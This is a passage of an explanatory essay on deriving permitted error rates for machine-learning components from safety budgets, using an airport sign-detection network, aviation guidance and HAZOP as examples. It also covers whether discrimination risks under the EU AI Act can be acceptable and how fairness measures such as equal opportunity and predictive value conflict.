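| 20% | about 1 in 260 | nearly 20 times |

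The miss rate can therefore be at most about 0.124 per image. This limit applies to the network's true error rate over all the images it could encounter. For the test, Pai sets a stricter limit of 0.1, or equivalently a *recall* (the share of true cases that the network finds) of at least 0.9. The gap leaves some room for the network to perform worse in real use than in the test.

The requirement looks surprisingly lax for aviation. A network may overlook the sign in one picture out of ten because it can still detect the sign in the others. The result is also sensitive to the details of the calculation. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead and settled on a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 detections. By the binomial formula, a network with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the acceptable rate.

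One of Pai's additional requirements is harder to defend. It limits the share of missed images in a set of 12 to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses are too many. A network with a miss rate of exactly 10% would miss three or more images for about one sign in nine, so it would often break this requirement while meeting the main one.

### When the images fail together

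The 12 images are not independent, because the same camera photographs the same sign 12 times in the same light within about a second. If mud covers half the sign, it does so in every image.

In the extreme case, the network recognises a sign in all 12 images or in none. With a miss rate of 10%, it then misses one sign in ten, 500 times the budget, and still passes the recall test.

Even much weaker dependence can put the system over budget. Suppose 1 sign in 100 is partly hidden, and the network misses 80% of the images of such signs but only 9.3% of the rest. Its overall miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system overlooks nearly all the partly hidden signs. It therefore misses about 1 sign in 100 overall, almost 50 times the budget. At the same overall miss rate per image, the system would stay within the budget only if such signs were rarer than about 1 in 6,500.

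The assumption also makes the requirement insensitive to the severity of the harm. If the regulator reclassified a missed sign as "major", perhaps because pilots had come to rely on the alert, the limit would become 100 times stricter. If the network kept the same share of that limit, the maximum miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to about 6% under this assumption, but from 0.02% to 0.0002% if the images failed together.

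Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the method on two grounds. First, the formula only sets the requirements, and the developer has to verify them with realistic, correlated images. Second, the requirements meet the budget "by construction", because Pai derived them from it mathematically. Pai reasons that random failure lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a network that meets the requirements will also meet the budget.

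The argument about verification works for Pai's full list of requirements, because the list still includes the original budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A developer who tests complete approaches to signs will find out if the misses cluster. The argument doesn't work for the 10% limit alone. That limit guarantees the budget only if the images are independent, which is the point in dispute, and the network that overlooks partly hidden signs meets the limit but exceeds the budget. To guarantee the budget however the misses cluster, a limit would have to allow for the worst pattern, in which misses always come in batches of exactly seven. That limit would be 7/12 of 2 in 10,000, or about 1 missed image in 8,600.

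The 10% limit can also reject a network that detects every sign. Suppose a network always misses the sign in the first 5 images, when the sign is still small, and always detects it in the remaining 7. Its miss rate per image is 42%.

The 10% is a useful target during development, when engineers want a quick way to compare versions of the network. Approval for use should instead be based on counting signs, and the network may produce fewer than 6 detections in at most 2 of 10,000 approaches. Testing this takes far more data, which is presumably why people prefer to count images.

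### False alarms and deliberate interference

Pai assumes that nothing near the taxiway could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and so leaves out false alarms. Without them, requiring fewer detections to confirm a sign always raises the allowed miss rate. The network could miss up to about 8% of the images if the system needed 7 detections, about 17% if it needed 5, and 49% if it needed only one.

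A real system could not work that way because it would raise too many false alarms. Suppose the network detects a sign where there is none in 1% of images. With a threshold of one detection, the system would raise a false alarm in 11% of all sets of 12 images, and the crew would soon ignore it. With a threshold of 6, it would do so in fewer than one in a billion sets. This assumes that the false detections are independent, which they would not be if the same red billboard caused them. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms, and plans to include false alarms later.

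Another assumption is that video processing introduces nothing misleading, such as adversarial changes (alterations designed to fool a network). For future work, Pai suggests reserving part of the permitted error rate for failures caused by disturbed or abnormal images, perhaps based on how often such images occur. That could work for rain on the lens, but it is less clear how it would work for an attacker, who decides how often such images occur and can put a sticker on the sign so that it appears in all 12 images.

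### Finding the failures that belong in the tree

A fault tree contains only the failures somebody has thought of. To find these failures, Dong and colleagues start with a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of specialists goes through the system part by part and applies guide words to each, such as "too much", "too late" or "no value". For each deviation these suggest, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and remedies.

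The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. One item in the study is the data that the object detector sends to the path-planning software. For the guide word "wrong value", the study lists misclassification as a cause and erratic navigation, collisions and failed inspections as consequences. The remedies include acoustic guidance, keeping a larger distance when the classification is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

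A single deviation can have several causes and several consequences, so the team cannot copy its results directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues add a step in which the team writes each scenario as a chain of events, from the cause through the intermediate events to the harm. Each chain then becomes a branch of the tree. One branch runs from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance from it.

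The team knows where the classifier's requirement belongs, but it still needs a number for the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues would like to base this number on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they note that data may be lacking and urge manufacturers and operators to collect it. Pai didn't have this problem because aviation has a table of limits. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants has the same problem as the makers of the underwater vehicle, because few employers keep records of the good applicants their recruiters overlooked.

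*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats the acceptable risk as an input from the developer. It names three sources for this input: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts, users and other stakeholders. This approach is broader than that of Dong and colleagues, who look mainly to established regulatory principles and human performance. It is also vaguer, because the guidance has no rule for settling disagreements among stakeholders.

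AMLAS is more useful for the lower-level steps. The developer first states what the learned component must do for the system to be safe, without mentioning any technology or metric, then translates this into requirements for the model. In one example, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. This becomes a requirement for the model to locate them to within 5 pixels and to detect anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

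Hawkins and colleagues use the 0.93 only as an illustration and give no calculation for it. To derive it, a developer would need to know how often pedestrians step out in front of the car, how many images the system takes of each, and how often the car could still stop after a late detection. Like the 95% accuracy advertised for the ranking program, the figure also doesn't specify how many true cases, here pedestrians, the component may miss.

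Under the same guidance, developers should consider the rest of the system when they set the model's share. A conventional backup sensor or a person who checks the output may justify a laxer requirement. For a program that screens X-ray images for cancer, the required true and false positive rates should reflect what human experts achieve and how thoroughly a clinician reviews the results. But people tend to trust a machine that is usually right (*automation bias*), and a clinician who has seen 500 correct results may only glance at the next one. Developers who count on human review should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch when working with the program. The pilot in Pai's example matters even more, because the whole budget follows from the assumption that the pilot is watching for signs.

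Developers usually argue that a component is safe by showing that it meets a set of requirements. In their templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard (2021) say that developers must also show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Pai's limit of 10% is well-defined, but it is incomplete without a limit on false alarms, and it is valid only to the extent that errors on different images are independent.

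### Why the requirement needs an operational domain

A miss rate is an average over images, so it has no value until somebody specifies which images and how often each kind occurs. A network with a recall of 0.9 on dry summer days may have a recall of 0.4 in freezing fog. If Pai's requirement doesn't specify an operational domain, a developer could meet it by testing only in good weather.

A classifier's error rate can depend on how often each kind of input occurs, even when the range of inputs stays the same. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial data, divided all possible inputs into a grid of 250 by 250 cells, and estimated the share of misclassified inputs in each cell. When every cell counted equally, the error rate was 0.30%. When they weighted the same estimates by how often inputs fell into each cell, it rose to 0.49%, because most mistakes were near the boundary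 between the classes, where the inputs were also concentrated.

For the braking system, the domain would have to specify at least the airports, the types of sign, the light, the weather and the camera position. Pai argues that the domain should cover unusual and extreme images as well as normal ones, and that the surrounding system should keep images from outside the domain away from the network. If the domain excludes fog, for instance, the system has to recognise fog and tell the crew that it has stopped looking for signs. The derived limit also applies only while conditions stay roughly the same. If an airport replaces its signs with a new design, the miss rate changes for every aircraft that lands there.

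European aviation authorities have adopted this idea. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), the guidelines of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) centre on descriptions of how people will use the system, its operational domain, and a separate *operational design domain* for the learned part.

### Errors that an average hides

Even with a well-described domain, an average error rate counts all errors equally. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 annoys the drivers behind, but reading it as 70 may kill someone. One network can therefore be far more dangerous than another even if both misread 1% of signs. The fault tree shows which errors lead to the harmful event, so the developer can set a strict limit for those and a looser one for the others.

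Errors can also be concentrated in a group that is rare in the test data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Suppose, using invented rates, that such a model detected 90% of cases in men but only 50% in women. In test data with the same mix of patients, it would detect 87% of cases overall, which would pass a requirement of 85%. In a hospital with as many female cases as male ones, it would detect 70%. It would miss half the women with kidney failure in both settings.

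The remedy, as with career breaks in the ranking program, is to set a separate limit for each condition that the risk analysis identified as dangerous. For the braking system, these might be darkness, rain and partly hidden signs. A limit for partly hidden signs would have exposed the network that misses 80% of them. Developers cannot set a limit for every combination of conditions, because three kinds of weather, three of light and ten types of sign already make 90 test sets, some with hardly any images. They have to choose which combinations to limit, and a condition that nobody thought of in the hazard study will not get a limit.

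### Aviation and automotive guidance

Regulators increasingly ask for this derivation. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to specify a link between a model's performance metrics and the safety assessment. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, responds by connecting a binary classifier's metrics to the ways it can fail, so that safety requirements can guide the classifier's development. Pai found that the 2024 edition of EASA's guidance did not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a failure budget.

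In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for turning its guidance into rules, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal would require a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone applies for authorisation to use AI in aviation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It would also limit how critical AI systems may be at first, and bar safety-related systems from learning while in use. The ban on learning helps with deriving an error-rate requirement, because a network that keeps changing has no fixed miss rate.

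The rules are not final. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. An automated version of the braking system might have no pilot present to notice the sign.

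The industry is writing its own standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) leaves out information security and covers only models that do not learn in use, up to assurance level C, which aviation normally associates with "major" failures. The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are consistent if a model counts as correct when it meets its permitted error rate, in which case safety depends mostly on how that rate is derived. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

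Military and automotive guidance also touches on this step. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) wants developers to define performance targets for AI components in their operating context and to show, with a confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the components meet them. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Its draft included a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in showing that an AI system is safe.

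## Can a risk of discrimination be acceptable?

A network that overlooks 2 no-entry signs in 10,000 approaches is within its permitted error rate. Suppose the provider of the program that ranks job applicants likewise allowed it to discriminate against 2 applicants in 10,000. Many lawyers would object that the provider may not set such a limit, because discrimination is unlawful however rarely it happens. If they are right, no risk of discrimination is acceptable, and a provider cannot derive a permitted error rate from one.

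### Discrimination, bias, error and unequal outcomes

Discrimination is a harm because it interferes with a person's right to equal treatment, which Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Roughly, an employer discriminates if it treats people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, or if it applies, without a good reason, a rule that disadvantages people who share such a characteristic. Bias, error and unequal outcomes can all occur without discrimination.

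ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Any program that ranks applicants is biased in this sense, since it is meant to prefer some of them. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a handbook for public bodies that combat discrimination, therefore separates this neutral meaning from bias that people object to on social, ethical or legal grounds. Statisticians use the word for an error that always goes in the same direction. A program that overrates every applicant by five points has such an error, but the ranking stays the same and nobody is worse off.

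Not every error a hiring program makes is discriminatory. It may reject a qualified man because it cannot read the typeface of his CV. An accurate program can also discriminate. If it correctly predicts that women in their thirties will leave the company a year sooner on average, and ranks them lower for it, those women lose the job because of their sex.

Outcomes can be unequal without discrimination. If 40% of the men who apply for a lorry-driving job have the required licence and only 10% of the women do, a fair shortlist will include a much larger share of the men than of the women.

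The AI Act defines neither bias nor a risk of discrimination, as Mittelstadt points out, although Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The planned European standard on bias covers only bias that the provider or deployer does not want. A provider that considers career breaks a useful signal might want its program to mark candidates down for them, and the standard would not cover that bias. Mittelstadt expects the standards to contain methods for measuring differences between groups, but no rule for deciding when a difference is discriminatory.

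### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A hiring program that deducts points because an applicant is a woman does this. The employer cannot defend the deduction by showing that it saves money or improves predictions. The employer can rely only on narrow exceptions written into the law, such as when a theatre wants a woman to play a woman.

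*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Marking down applicants for career breaks, for example, can put women at such a disadvantage. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that rejects application letters from a disproportionate number of people of one ethnicity. Such a rule can be indirect discrimination even if the employer did not intend the effect, but the employer can defend it by showing *objective justification*. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the rule must serve a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary", which is judged on all the circumstances of the case.

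Suppose a hospital wants surgeons who have operated recently. That aim is legitimate, and marking down applicants for a three-year break from work may serve it, but the rule is not necessary if a short test of current skills would serve the aim equally well. An employer hiring an office clerk would have an even weaker case for the rule. The same program, with the same gap between women and men, could therefore be lawful in the hospital and unlawful in the office.

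This is awkward for a provider that sells to both. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that legislators often write rules of this kind for judges, who decide single cases after the event. It is difficult to turn the rules into standards that a provider can apply in advance.

Objective justification also differs from an acceptance criterion. In law, a disadvantage that the employer can justify is not discrimination at all, so justifying it does not mean tolerating a small amount of discrimination. The law has no general rate below which an unjustified disadvantage becomes acceptable.

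### The objection, premise by premise

The argument against accepting any risk of discrimination goes roughly like this:

1. To accept a residual risk, a provider has to compare its magnitude with a criterion.
2. The magnitude depends on the probability of the harm and on its severity.
3. Discrimination is the breach of a right, and a breach has no degrees. Either the provider respects the right or it violates it.
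4. The risk therefore has no magnitude that the provider could compare with anything.
5. So no residual risk of discrimination can be acceptable.

*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes the view behind the third premise, that rights are moral boundaries that protect human dignity. A court can find a violation without asking what the victim lost, and an assessor who counts only measurable losses will overlook everyone whose rights were violated without lasting consequences.

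Even if the third premise is true and discrimination has no degrees, the fourth doesn't follow. Death has no degrees either, yet HSE limits the risk of dying at work to 1 in 1,000 a year. An event that either happens or doesn't still has a probability, and a provider can count how often it happens.

The argument also needs the premise that no benefit can make up for the breach. Prinzie supplied it in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a European standards forum. A system that wrongly rejects a student may infringe the right to education, and its benefits typically cannot compensate for that. Prinzie added that many methods exist for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking, and asked for suggestions. The only reply recommended interdisciplinary work, transparency and involving the people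 affected, but it offered no method for setting an acceptable level of risk.

With the extra premise, the argument gives a good reason why a company may not trade an applicant's right for its own savings, but it doesn't show that every risk is unacceptable. Any way of choosing staff, including an interview with a conscientious manager, carries some risk of discrimination, and if no such risk were acceptable, nobody could hire anyone. Article 9(5) of the AI Act also implies that some risks to fundamental rights are acceptable, since it requires providers to judge that every residual risk is acceptable.

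One distinction from the objection still holds, between suspecting a discriminatory gap and knowing about one. A provider that has searched thoroughly and found no such gap can reasonably accept the remaining probability that one exists. But if the provider has found that its program rejects qualified women three times as often as qualified men, calling this a residual risk is misleading, because it is a known practice that the provider must justify or stop.

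### Absolute and qualified rights

The third premise is doubtful for many rights. The text of prEN 18228 published by iTeh Standards distinguishes *absolute rights*, which nobody may limit even in a state of emergency, from *qualified rights*, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. Freedom from torture is the standard example of an absolute right. Privacy is a qualified right, since the police may search a house with a warrant. For other rights, the draft's definitions refer to the case law of the EU courts.

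Protection from discrimination has features of both absolute and qualified rights. The ban on direct discrimination works almost like an absolute right, because its exceptions are few and fixed in advance. The law on indirect discrimination resembles a qualified right, because almost any employer may try to justify its rule.

*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large online platforms, treats an interference with a qualified right as an infringement only if it is not justified. Assessors using the toolkit judge how serious the interference is, because whether it is an infringement is often a question for lawyers.

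prEN 18228 counts every interference as harm, whether or not it is justified. A provider following the draft therefore has to list lawful interferences among its risks, and can consider their justification only when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. prEN 18228 evidently treats acceptance criteria for such interferences as possible, since it has an annex on setting them, but the annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it.

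The note that interference requires no detriment greatly changes the figures. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants have had a career break, and the program fails to shortlist 5 qualified people among them. Five people are harmed if the harm is a lost chance of an interview, but if unequal treatment is enough, arguably all 150 are, including those the program shortlisted. The number of harms rises thirtyfold, while the average harm becomes much less severe.

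Under the draft, some fundamental rights are *privately enforceable*, meaning that companies as well as governments have a legal duty to protect them. The draft gives anti-discrimination laws as one example of a source of such duties. According to *It's complicated* (2025), scholars debate how far the Charter itself applies between private parties, but applying the AI Act assumes that it does to some extent.

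### Measuring an interference

Malgieri and Santos agree that a violation is a yes-or-no matter but argue that interferences vary in seriousness. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming them in the crowd is worse, filming them in their living room through a window is worse again, and filming them on the toilet is clearly a violation. The EU's Court of Justice also treats interference as a matter of degree. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that courts must measure how serious an interference is and check that the public interest behind it is important enough. In *Google Spain* (2014), it held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference.

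These judgments concern privacy and personal data, and the Court only compares how serious one interference is with another. Discrimination can be compared in the same way fairly easily. For example, missing one interview is less serious than being shut out of a profession. But ranking harms by severity is not enough to set an acceptable failure rate.

Some human rights scholars don't want to put numbers on rights at all, and the European Commission stated in 2021 that it could not quantify the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) reply in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that courts already put numbers on rights when they award damages. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. This is a weak reply if the aim is to set an acceptable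 level of risk, because the €400 compensates for a past violation and does not permit the Commission to commit more violations for the same payment.

Most of the proposed methods avoid money and use ratings or legal reasoning:

- Malgieri and Santos rate severity as low, medium or high on three kinds of evidence. They look at the legal rules infringed (including for how long, how widely and whether anyone can undo it), at how serious individuals, groups and society consider it, and at what it changes in people's lives. They leave out the offender's intention, which in their view matters only for the fine.
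- Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out elements of a model template for such assessments. As Malgieri and Santos describe the approach, experts judge how grave the consequences are and how much effort it would take to reverse them. They object that nobody has explained in enough detail how to assess gravity.
- Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, work through situations in which a customer might use the system, and ask in each which rights it promotes or damages and which should prevail. Their conclusions are *defeasible*, meaning that a new fact can overturn them.

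An assessor using the last method might start from the conclusion that the ranking program should not mark down career breaks. The hospital's need for surgeons with recent practice would overturn that conclusion, and a good skills test would restore it. A court would reason in a similar way about objective justification. Ferrigno and colleagues have not yet turned the method into a formal model. Ratings are quicker to produce, but Malgieri and Santos insist that severity cannot simply be calculated and that a person must weigh all the circumstances. Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same program differently.

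### How Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall read the AI Act

In a paper published in August 2026, Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that protecting rights and measuring risk are compatible, because the Act uses risk to balance competing interests. They divide this balancing into two steps.

In step one, lawmakers weigh the possible harm to people's rights against the purpose of the system. The Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, for instance, but allows the same intrusion for medical or safety reasons. In step two, lawmakers weigh the resulting risk against the burden that regulation would place on companies and authorities. Depending on the result, they ban the system, impose requirements on it or leave it alone.

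Gil Gasiola and colleagues also reject multiplying probability by severity. Suppose one harm has a severity of 1,000 points and a probability of 1 in 100,000, and another has a severity of 1 point and a probability of 1 in 10. Multiplication gives 0.01 for the grave harm and 0.1 for the trivial one, so the trivial harm appears ten times as important. They favour a *severity-first* approach, in which an assessor judges severity first and estimates probabilities only for harms above a severity threshold. They find this approach in the Act, which largely forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, however rarely it might cause harm. If a system interferes with the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose, although a very low probability might still lead to strict requirements instead of a ban.

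This account of how lawmakers sorted AI systems into classes is convincing, but it is less convincing as a guide to residual risk under Article 9(5). Elected lawmakers balanced rights against useful purposes when they wrote the lists. It doesn't follow that a provider may do the same for its own product, where it would also be weighing its own revenue against those rights.

Gil Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call it *risk hacking*. If providers and deployers choose how to calculate risk, they can pick the interpretation that gives the lowest result. The easiest way to lower the result is to redefine the event. For example, a ranking program might receive 1,000 applications, 10 of them from qualified people with a career break, and wrongly drop each of those 10 with a probability of 50%.

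| Event whose probability the provider reports | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given application leads to the wrongful rejection of someone with a career break | 0.5% |
| A given qualified applicant with a career break is wrongly rejected | 50% |
| At least one such rejection happens in the round, if the cases are independent | 99.9% |

All three figures are correct, so a provider could report only the 0.5% without lying. It could also make the risk look smaller by collecting little data. If it never tests its program on applicants over 60, it will observe no wrongful rejections in that group and might report a probability of zero. Gil Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would give the reader all three figures.

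The paper predicts risk hacking from incentives but cites no company that has done it. Ignorance may be just as common. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), drew on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. It found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. It also warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

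Outside checks would help against both. Mittelstadt explains that Article 77 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, entitles equality bodies named by their governments to see a provider's documentation and to request further tests if that documentation is insufficient. These bodies can then find out which event the provider chose, but only afterwards. Orwat and colleagues agree with Fraser and Bello y Villarino that decisions about acceptable levels need democratic legitimacy, and they extend this to the choice of metrics.

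### The same number of errors, spread or concentrated

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 200 of them from an ethnic minority, and an employer can choose between two programs.

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Even program | Uneven program |
|---|---|---|
| From the minority | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Others | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

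If two programs wrongly reject people at the same rate, and every wrongful rejection counts the same, they carry the same risk. But the program whose errors fall unevenly across groups probably discriminates, while the one whose errors fall evenly probably doesn't. A limit on the total error rate therefore can't rule out discrimination.

At the 5% rate that applies to everyone else, the uneven program would have rejected 10 minority applicants instead of 60. About 50 of the rejections are therefore due to the disparity, but nobody can tell which 50. Because the harm is visible only when the groups are compared, an engineer can't single out the discriminatory rejections and give them extra weight in the calculation.

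A program whose errors are spread evenly across legally protected groups could still concentrate them on people whom discrimination law doesn't protect, such as tenants in poor districts. A risk analysis can still cover these people. The category of *vulnerable groups* in prEN 18228 includes people whose social or economic circumstances expose them to more risk, even temporarily, for example after losing a job.

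### A small disadvantage for many or a large one for a few

Suppose one program lowers the chance of an interview from 10% to 9.9% for each of 100,000 women, and another excludes 1,000 women who would each have had a 10% chance. In both cases, women lose 100 interviews.

A provider that first looks at the severity for each person would investigate the exclusion and might never examine the small reduction. Gil Gasiola and colleagues recognise that small harms add up, as when many social media posts each slightly affect a user's mental health. Their severity-first approach works for such cases only if severity includes the number of people affected. Even then, somebody has to decide how many small harms equal a large one, because ranking harms by severity doesn't determine that number. On a four-level scale from low to very high, one very high harm equals 8 low harms if each level counts twice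 as much as the one below, and 1,000 if each counts ten times as much.

The exclusion is worse because it can deny the same woman an interview at every employer that uses the program, which the totals don't show. Suppose 20 employers use it and she applies to all of them. The small reduction lowers her chance of at least one interview from 87.8% to 87.6%, if the decisions are independent, while exclusion lowers it to zero.

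The small reduction still matters. Orwat and colleagues note that a human decision-maker reaches a limited number of people, while an AI system can apply the same rules to everyone, so even a slight bias can affect a large part of the population. The bias may also be cheap to correct, since the provider has to change only one program. If so, an employer would struggle to argue that even a small disadvantage is necessary.

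### A program that discriminates less than the managers it replaces

Suppose a company's managers wrongly reject 30% of qualified minority applicants and 10% of other qualified applicants. A program would lower the minority applicants' rate to 20% and leave the other rate unchanged. Of 200 qualified minority applicants, it would wrongly reject 40 instead of 60. A provider that compares its program with the managers' decisions would call this an improvement and accept the risk.

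The comparison with past discrimination would be a weak defence in court. Having discriminated more in the past does not give the employer a legitimate aim, and whether a rule is necessary depends on the alternatives available now. If the provider could retrain the program so that it wrongly rejected only 12% of qualified minority applicants and worked equally well, the employer could hardly justify a rate of 20%.

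But a ban on the program would leave the decisions to the managers, and 20 more people would lose their chance. The law forbids the managers to discriminate too, but it is hard to enforce against people who each make a few decisions and seldom write down their reasons. The program can at least be tested on thousands of applications. On the other hand, an applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can try another company, but this helps little if the program rejected them and the other company uses it too.

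The most defensible answer is probably to let the program replace the managers if nobody can find a workable alternative that discriminates less, and to search for one again regularly. The program's improvement over the managers is a reason to prefer it, but the employer still has to justify the gap that remains.

### A prohibition, a limit or a duty to justify

The view that a breach has no degrees leads to a prohibition rather than a permitted failure rate. For the ranking program, the requirement might be that the ranking must not change, even once, when a tester alters only the applicant's stated sex. This suits direct discrimination, but a program that discriminates indirectly, for example by marking applicants down for career breaks, could pass.

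If interferences have degrees, a provider can set a limit, for example that the false negative rate for women may exceed the rate for men by at most two percentage points. Testers can check whether a system meets this limit, and the check reveals the effect of career breaks. But someone has to choose the limit, and risk hacking is a strong reason not to leave that choice to the provider alone.

The law on indirect discrimination leads to a duty to justify the rule that causes the disadvantage. The provider or employer has to state the rule's aim, show that the rule serves it, and record which less discriminatory alternatives it tried and why they failed. This duty fits the law best and is the hardest to test, because a tester can check that the record exists but not whether a judge would accept it.

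A provider can combine a ban on direct discrimination with a numerical limit that serves as an alarm for indirect discrimination. If the gap exceeds two points, the provider may not sell the program until it has removed the gap or justified it for the particular job. Staying below two points would not make a known gap lawful, so the provider should still correct it if a cheap correction is available.

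## Fairness measures and the limits set on them

A *fairness measure* is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors between groups. A provider that limits the gap between women and men to two percentage points has to decide which measure the limit applies to. Its ranking program could shortlist equal shares of women and men but leave out a far larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men. It could also leave out equal shares of the qualified applicants in both groups but shortlist a smaller share of women overall. These measures often conflict mathematically, so the risk analysis has to determine which matters most for a particular system.

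### Four measures

Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the program shortlists the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. A is the applicant's group, here w for women and m for men, and the vertical bar means "given that".

- *Demographic parity*: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = m). The program shortlists the same share of women as of men.
- *Equal opportunity*: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = w) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = m). It shortlists the same share of the qualified women as of the qualified men, so both groups have the same false negative rate.
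- *Equalised odds*: the same equation holds for Y = 1 and for Y = 0, so both groups also have the same false positive rate.
- *Equal predictive value*: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = w) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = m). Of the women on the shortlist, the same share are qualified as of the men on it.

The second and third measures come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Predictive value is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both count unqualified people on the shortlist. Predictive value depends on the share of the shortlist that is unqualified, while the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who were shortlisted.

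All four measures use only counts of applicants, decisions and qualifications. Hardt and colleagues show that such measures cannot distinguish between systems that reach the same counts in different ways. A program that deducts points from women could produce the same counts as one that requires a driving licence, so passing a statistical test doesn't rule out direct discrimination. Deleting applicants' sex from the data doesn't rule out bias either, since a program can infer sex from other details, such as a career break.

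### Matching the measure to the harm

The main harm in the ranking program's risk analysis is that a qualified person loses the chance of an interview. Equal opportunity measures this harm directly. The false positive rate matters less, because an applicant shortlisted by mistake gets an interview and loses little.

In criminal justice, a false positive can lead to prison. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a policy under which defendants with a high risk score get a longer sentence than the rest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average sentence between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. If a high score adds 12 months and the rates are 40% and 20%, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve 2.4 months more on average than those in the second. The provider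 of such a system should therefore limit the gap in false positive rates. If a high score led to extra support instead of a longer sentence, the gap in false negative rates would matter more.

Unequal predictive value causes harm by affecting how people use the system's recommendations. If 80% of the shortlisted men are suitable but only 50% of the shortlisted women are, recruiters will learn to distrust the system's recommendations of women, which will harm the qualified women on the list.

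Demographic parity tracks the exclusion of a whole group, whatever the reason. Hardt and colleagues object that a program can satisfy it by choosing qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportions, which may happen by accident if the training data included few women. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate program whenever the groups differ in their share of qualified people.

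But demographic parity is the only one of the four that a tester can check without knowing who is qualified, which is a considerable advantage when that judgement is prejudiced. Suppose 40 of 100 women could do the job, but recruiters recognise only 20 of them as qualified. A program that shortlists 16 of those 20, and no other women, appears to have a false negative rate of 20%. Its true rate is 60%, because it missed 24 of the 40. A large gap in selection rates would at least give the provider a reason to examine the recruiters' judgements.

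### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people with a *base rate* p, the share of true cases, who are here the qualified applicants. Write FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates and PPV for the predictive value. The program shortlists Np × (1 − FNR) qualified people and N(1 − p) × FPR unqualified ones. On a shortlist with predictive value PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for every qualified one. Therefore

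N(1 − p) × FPR ÷ [Np × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

N cancels, and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

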